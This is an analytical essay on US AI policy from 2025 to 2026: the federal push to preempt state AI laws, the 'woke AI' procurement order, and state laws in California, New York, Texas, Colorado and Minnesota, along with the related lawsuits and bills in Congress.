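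In a *New York Times* op-ed on 5 June, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Leading AI companies would have to publish how they planned to test for and reduce catastrophic risks, then disclose what they had done before releasing a model. Biden's order had required companies to report similar information to the Commerce Department, whereas Amodei wanted them to post it on their websites. Kak welcomed an executive's support for regulation but said companies have a conflict of interest and shouldn't set the agenda. Her objection also applies to Amodei's proposal, since a company could comply fully by publishing a weak safety plan.

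### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July, three weeks after the Senate vote, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a 28-page document with three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The innovation pillar covers deregulation, freely downloadable models, wider use of AI in government and research into how models work. Under infrastructure, the administration proposed faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants. The international pillar combines selling American AI to allies with tighter export controls and federal testing of frontier models for national security risks. Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed the introduction, which describes the contents as policy recommendations. Agencies or Congress would have to act before most of the plan took effect.

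Feiner reported in *Trump unveils his plan to put AI in everything* that much of the plan repeated bipartisan language about American leadership in AI. Reactions split mainly over regulation. NetChoice, a tech industry group, praised a government that would help the private sector and "otherwise, get out of the way". In a statement quoted by Tech Brew (2025), AI Now's directors said the plan was written by Big Tech interests. The Future of Life Institute was pleased that the administration recognised risks such as bioweapons but objected that it still relied on companies' voluntary commitments.

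The administration also wanted to change what AI systems say. It told the standards agency NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" (DEI) from its AI risk framework, though The Verge's *Breaking down Trump's big gift to the AI industry* found that the words "misinformation" and "climate change" weren't in the framework. A second recommendation was that agencies buy large language models, the technology behind chatbots, only from developers whose systems were "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Trump signed an order to that effect the same day and said Americans didn't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models (Michigan Public, 2025).

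### Robertson on the "woke AI" order

In *The White House orders tech companies to make AI bigoted again*, Robertson argued that Trump was using government contracts to push his politics into everyone's chatbots. Trump's order requires models bought by agencies to be truthful and nonpartisan, and names DEI as a dogma they must avoid. His definition of DEI includes suppressing facts about race or sex, but also "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Robertson thought this effectively required companies to rewrite whole areas of knowledge that recognize injustice.

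With OpenAI and xAI each holding a recent $200 million defence contract, Robertson expected companies to find it easier to change their whole product line than to sell agencies a separate version, even though the order applies only to government purchases. A company could in principle make a separate version, perhaps just by adding hidden instructions on certain topics, but she noted that steering a model consistently is expensive, especially towards a standard as broad and changeable as Trump's. She also doubted that officials angered by a consumer chatbot would care that the government used a different version.

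Robertson also objected to the order's choice of examples. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* describes a model, Google's Gemini in 2024, that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its images. Robertson agreed that Google had blundered, but pointed out that the company had been trying to correct a well-documented bias in the other direction. The order has no comparable complaint about xAI's chatbot Grok questioning the Holocaust. Greenhalgh (2025), who linked to her article on 24 July, raised the underlying question of how to determine what is true or accurate.

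Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favours new technology, thought the order was "pretty light touch, frankly". In WCCB Charlotte's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, he said it doesn't require or forbid particular outputs and only makes developers disclose any deliberate steering. OpenAI said it believed ChatGPT already complied. The order's text partly supports Chilson, because it targets judgements that developers "intentionally encode" and exempts those that a user asks for or can readily see. Robertson thought no executive should trust this exemption, because Trump had long accused Google of rigging its search results against him.

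Chilson was mostly describing what the order demands, while Robertson was predicting what companies would do to avoid trouble with the people enforcing it. The difference matters in court. Kit Walsh of EFF told The Verge that the government may choose which services it buys but can't make a developer stop offering other ideas to everyone else. If companies change their consumer products out of caution, there may be no government demand to challenge. Robertson made a strong case that companies had a motive to make such changes, but her article doesn't show whether they did. She wrote it before the White House budget office had issued its guidance, which was due within 120 days.

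### The funding threat after the vote

The Action Plan also revived the idea of using federal money against state AI laws. The White House advised agencies with discretionary AI funding to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and to limit awards where state rules might make the money less effective. Feiner wrote that this effectively resurrected the moratorium. Like Cruz's version, it left states free to regulate at the risk of losing federal money.

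The new threat had less legal force than Cruz's proposal. Cruz wanted Congress to attach the condition to BEAD by statute, while the White House could only advise agencies to act "consistent with applicable law", within the discretion Congress had given them. The administration also said it did not want to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". It didn't define "prudent" or "burdensome", so a state legislature could not know in advance which of its laws would cost it money.

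That vagueness could make the threat more useful to the administration. The Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House's pro-innovation artificial intelligence 'action plan'* observed that agencies could reward or punish states at their discretion, and suggested that universities might lose access to a $100 million National Science Foundation programme for AI research. An agency could cut off one state's funding and spare another state with a similar law. Robertson had objected to the Take It Down Act on similar grounds, though she isn't known to have applied the argument to state funding.

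The White House also suggested an approach that didn't depend on money. It asked the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, to examine whether state AI laws interfered with the commission's duties under the Communications Act of 1934. The commission might have been able to override some state laws without a new vote in Congress, but it would first have had to show that the act gave it power over AI.

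Republican leaders also kept pursuing preemption in Congress. By 17 November 2025 they were reportedly considering adding it to the annual defence bill, according to the Center for American Progress, and Trump publicly backed the effort the next day. In December he put the funding threat into an executive order.

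## The December 2025 order and the state laws it targets

Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, five months after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium. On New Year's Day, Robertson published *Meet the new tech laws of 2026*, a guide for The Verge to the tech rules taking effect that year. Most came from the states, and several were the sort of law Trump wanted to stop. Since then, Colorado has repealed the one law Trump singled out, the Justice Department has twice gone to court to support Elon Musk's company xAI, and members of Congress have drafted new bills that would override the states.

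### How the order works

In the Federal Register text of *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump made three complaints about state AI laws. He said that together the laws create a patchwork that start-ups struggle to follow, that some require companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some regulate business outside the state's borders. His only specific example was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

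The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force. Its only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with Trump's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Its lawyers can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and identify those the task force should consider. The list had to include any law that makes AI models alter their "truthful outputs", and any that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. Commerce could also name state laws it thought promoted innovation.

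Trump told Commerce to make states on the list ineligible for "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, the federal broadband program. These funds pay for things other than building networks. The threat is narrower than Cruz's 2025 proposal, which on its broadest reading could have cost a state its whole share. But Trump also told every agency to consider putting conditions on its discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the money lasted, so the administration would in effect be negotiating the moratorium through individual grants.

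The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to start considering a national disclosure standard for AI models within 90 days after Commerce publishes its list. The standard would override conflicting state rules. The order directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful outputs.

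Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress. The bill cannot propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most aspects of AI data centres, or a state government's own use of AI. Those exemptions apply only to the proposed bill, so the task force could still sue over a child-safety law.

### Why the order can't cancel state laws

A president can tell federal lawyers to sue a state, but only a court can strike down the state's law. Companies have to obey the law until a judge blocks it or the state agrees to hold off on enforcing it. Trump acknowledged such limits in the order, which requires agencies to act "consistent with applicable law" and allows them to withhold broadband money only as far as federal law permits.

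The administration replies that some state laws already violate the Constitution or existing federal statutes, so it needs no new power to challenge them. It agrees that Congress should set the national standard and describes the order as a way to restrain the worst state laws until then. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Trump is legislating by decree, but it doesn't show that the lawsuits would succeed.

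The commerce argument, for instance, has a recent precedent against it. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. An AI company would need to show more than the inconvenience of changing a national product to suit California.

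The argument about deception is more inventive. Federal law forbids companies from deceiving customers. The argument is that if a state makes a company alter a truthful output, the company can comply only by deceiving someone, so the state law must give way. But a state law that does this is hard to find. Colorado's law required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination, and a lender that stops using a biased credit score hasn't obviously lied to anybody. An FTC policy statement would also only show courts how the agency interprets its statute.

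### California and New York in Robertson's guide

Robertson opened her guide by calling 2025 a year of "deep congressional dysfunction" in which state legislatures kept passing laws. She wrote that the Trump administration aimed to ban state AI laws "altogether", linking to a Verge column about a leaked draft of the order. That overstates the reach of the order Trump signed, which targets laws the administration considers onerous and allows for state laws it likes. She correctly predicted that the fight would continue into 2026.

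California had the most AI entries on her list. The best known is SB 53, which requires major AI companies to publish details of their safety and security practices and protects whistleblowers. Robertson described it as a revised version of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 after a heated fight. She gave SB 53's start date as 1 January 2026. The law resembles the federal transparency standard that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed during the moratorium debate. It is also an obvious candidate for the order's objection to compelled disclosure, and the communications commission's proposed standard could replace it if the commission has the authority.

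SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Companies must have procedures for preventing suicidal ideation and self-harm, and every few hours they must remind users they know to be children that the chatbot isn't human. Robertson called it one of the first regulations of its kind and reported that it, too, would take effect on 1 January. If Congress passed the bill Trump described, the child-safety exemption would probably preserve at least the reminders for children. Whether it would also preserve protections for adults would depend on how Congress defined child safety.

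Robertson placed SB 942 later in the year because California had postponed it from January to 2 August 2026, with further duties for companies in 2027 and 2028. The law requires covered companies to offer tools for detecting AI-generated content. She thought it addressed a serious problem but called the subject "incredibly messy", which fits the doubts about watermarks she had expressed on *Decoder* two years earlier. She added that SB 942, like the other rules, depended on states keeping the right to regulate AI.

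She concluded that these laws made California "a test case for how far state AI laws can push". That still seems right about disclosure, because SB 53 applies to the companies that build the most advanced models and a court ruling on it would affect similar laws elsewhere. But the Justice Department's first intervention against a state AI law was in Colorado, and its argument was about discrimination. A federal victory there would have done little to settle whether California can make a company publish its safety plans.

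The same question applies to New York's RAISE Act as to SB 53. The act sets safety and transparency rules for developers of large models. Robertson reported that supporters had promoted it as a landmark, but that it had been "significantly stripped down" at the last minute and would probably matter less as a result. She expected it to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, which was the timetable in the bill legislators first passed. The amendments Hochul negotiated moved the date to 1 January 2027.

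### Texas and the Republican split

According to Robertson, Texas's HB 149 also took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits using AI to incite harm, capture biometric identifiers, or discriminate by characteristics such as race and gender or by "political viewpoint". Robertson expected the law to be another test of Trump's campaign against state laws, and thought it highlighted a split between state and federal Republicans.

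Republicans are certainly split, as Sarah Huckabee Sanders's opposition to the 2025 moratorium showed, but Texas's HB 149 is weaker evidence of this than Robertson suggests. Texas legislators passed the law months before Trump signed his order, so they weren't defying it, and their concern about political discrimination is close to his complaint about biased AI. The order lets the administration leave Texas alone while challenging a discrimination rule in a Democratic state. If that happened, it would support Robertson's argument about selective enforcement more than her argument about a divided party.

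Democrats are also divided. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, publicly supported the ten-year moratorium, as EPIC pointed out, but the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, opposed it.

### Colorado replaces its law

Robertson described Colorado's SB 24-205 as a "named target" of the administration. The law required companies to disclose information about high-risk AI systems and to take "reasonable care to protect consumers" from algorithmic discrimination. Colorado had already delayed it from February 2026, and Robertson gave 30 June as the new date, but it never took effect.

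xAI sued to block it on 9 April. On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case, the first time it had intervened in a challenge to a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Its central claim was that Colorado had violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, explain that the claim has two parts: the law compelled companies to discriminate, and it also permitted them to.

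In the first part, the argument is that Colorado told companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their systems affected people of different races and sexes, but some differences are inevitable, so companies afraid of liability would adjust their systems until the results matched across groups. According to a passage from *xAI v. Weiser* reproduced by Gibson (2026), "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". The second part concerns an exemption for algorithms meant to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination". Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the department's Civil Rights Division, said in the Justice Department (2026) announcement that such laws make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

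The exemption was the law's more vulnerable point, because it expressly treated some discrimination as acceptable. The prediction is less certain, because a company could take reasonable care by testing a hiring tool and removing an input unrelated to the job, without setting a target for each group.

No court decided the question. xAI and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked for a pause, and on 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement. Meanwhile, Colorado's legislators were preparing to replace the law. They introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May and passed it 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Polis signed it on 14 May.

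The National Law Review attributed the rewrite partly to pressure from the Trump administration. xAI's lawsuit can't have started the rewrite, because a working group convened by Polis had published a narrower framework on 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued. Polis already sympathized with the industry's complaints before Trump issued the order. So the order may well have helped weaken a state law it had no power to cancel, but it's hard to say how much it contributed.

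The new law regulates automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, including decisions on jobs, housing, loans, insurance and healthcare. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises its main duties:

- Developers must tell the businesses using their tools what the tools are for, what categories of data they trained them on, and what limitations they know of.
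- Businesses must notify people who interact with such a tool. If it leads to a decision against someone, they have 30 days to explain its role in plain language.
- People can ask for the personal data the tool used, correct factual errors, and request meaningful human review of an adverse decision.

A rejected job applicant could therefore find out that software had scored the application and ask a person to reconsider it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the change as a move from regulating high-risk systems to requiring transparency and giving consumers rights. The state's summary mentions no general duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, though people can still sue under existing discrimination law.

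The privacy group EPIC objected that Colorado's law exempts many of the industries likely to use these tools, and that only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before suing. In Robertson's terms, the law depends on one official's willingness to act, although that official doesn't answer to Trump.

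The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that a federal proposal in July 2026, two months after the repeal, still cited the old ban on algorithmic discrimination. The lawsuit is still open. Under the April agreement, xAI must ask for an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules, and may amend its complaint to challenge the new law. The Justice Department's equal-protection argument would need substantial changes because it targeted duties and an exemption that Colorado has repealed.

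*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement remained suspended. At the hearing on 26 October, business groups complained that the proposed rules might conflict with existing laws and left them little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Jena Griswold, Colorado's secretary of state, then won the election for attorney general, as Law360 reported in *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*, and will inherit the law and the lawsuit.

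### Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools

xAI has had less success in Minnesota, which banned AI "nudification" technology from 1 August 2026. The law covers tools that add realistic intimate body parts to an image that didn't show them, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the ban restricts speech because of its content and sweeps in too much lawful expression. The Justice Department filed in support of the company, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

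On 4 September, a federal judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after it passed to sue. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that the judge also saw no irreparable harm and thought the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state. But the judge didn't discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free-speech argument, so the ruling doesn't settle whether states may ban such tools. xAI appealed the same day.

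The Justice Department has now supported Musk's company in two states, but this is not enough to show the favouritism Robertson described in her essay on the Take It Down Act. Showing that would require a comparable case in which the department declined to help a company Trump disliked. The Colorado case is poor evidence because Trump had attacked that law four months before xAI sued, and the administration had reason to oppose it whoever the plaintiff was. The Minnesota case is more awkward for the administration, because Trump had himself signed a federal law against publishing sexual deepfakes. However, a person can support punishing those who publish the images and still think a ban on the software goes too far.

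Six months after the order, other states were "increasingly" regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Mills reports that since 1 October Connecticut has required employers to disclose in mass-layoff notices whether AI contributed to the layoffs.

### The June order and secret reviews

While challenging state rules, Trump set up the voluntary federal review of frontier models through his order of 2 June 2026. Critics doubt that the programme is fully voluntary. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reported that a nonprofit ethics watchdog sued in September for records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime". A company that wants federal contracts, or help against a state law, may find it hard to decline an invitation from the White House. Secrecy also makes it harder to know whether officials treat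 rival companies alike, whereas under SB 53 anyone can read and compare what companies publish.

### The 2026 bills in Congress

Two days after the June order, Jay Obernolte, who had defended the 2025 moratorium, released a draft bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In return, it would bar states from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Kelley (2026) notes in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also put existing federal AI programmes into statute, which would stop a future president from ending them unilaterally.

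This is a much better deal for the states than the original moratorium, which offered no federal safety rules in return. Of the laws on Robertson's list, SB 53 and the RAISE Act look most likely to be overridden, because they regulate the companies that develop large models. SB 243, HB 149 and Colorado's new law mostly govern how people use AI or how other people's use of it affects them, so they would have a good chance of surviving. Courts would have to decide where development ends, since a chatbot's maker may need to retrain the model to meet a state's safety rules.

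Not all safety advocates were satisfied. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted one group's view that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The White House has offered to trade preemption for online safety bills, which is close to what Marsha Blackburn had demanded when she turned against the moratorium.

By September, Senate negotiators were considering a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Even Biden's order did not go that far. Robertson's warning about selective enforcement would apply strongly to such a law, because an administration could delay one company's model while approving a rival's, and states would have less power to step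 in.

Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, so the proposal had plenty of competition. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI than before, but warned that the process might not be quick.
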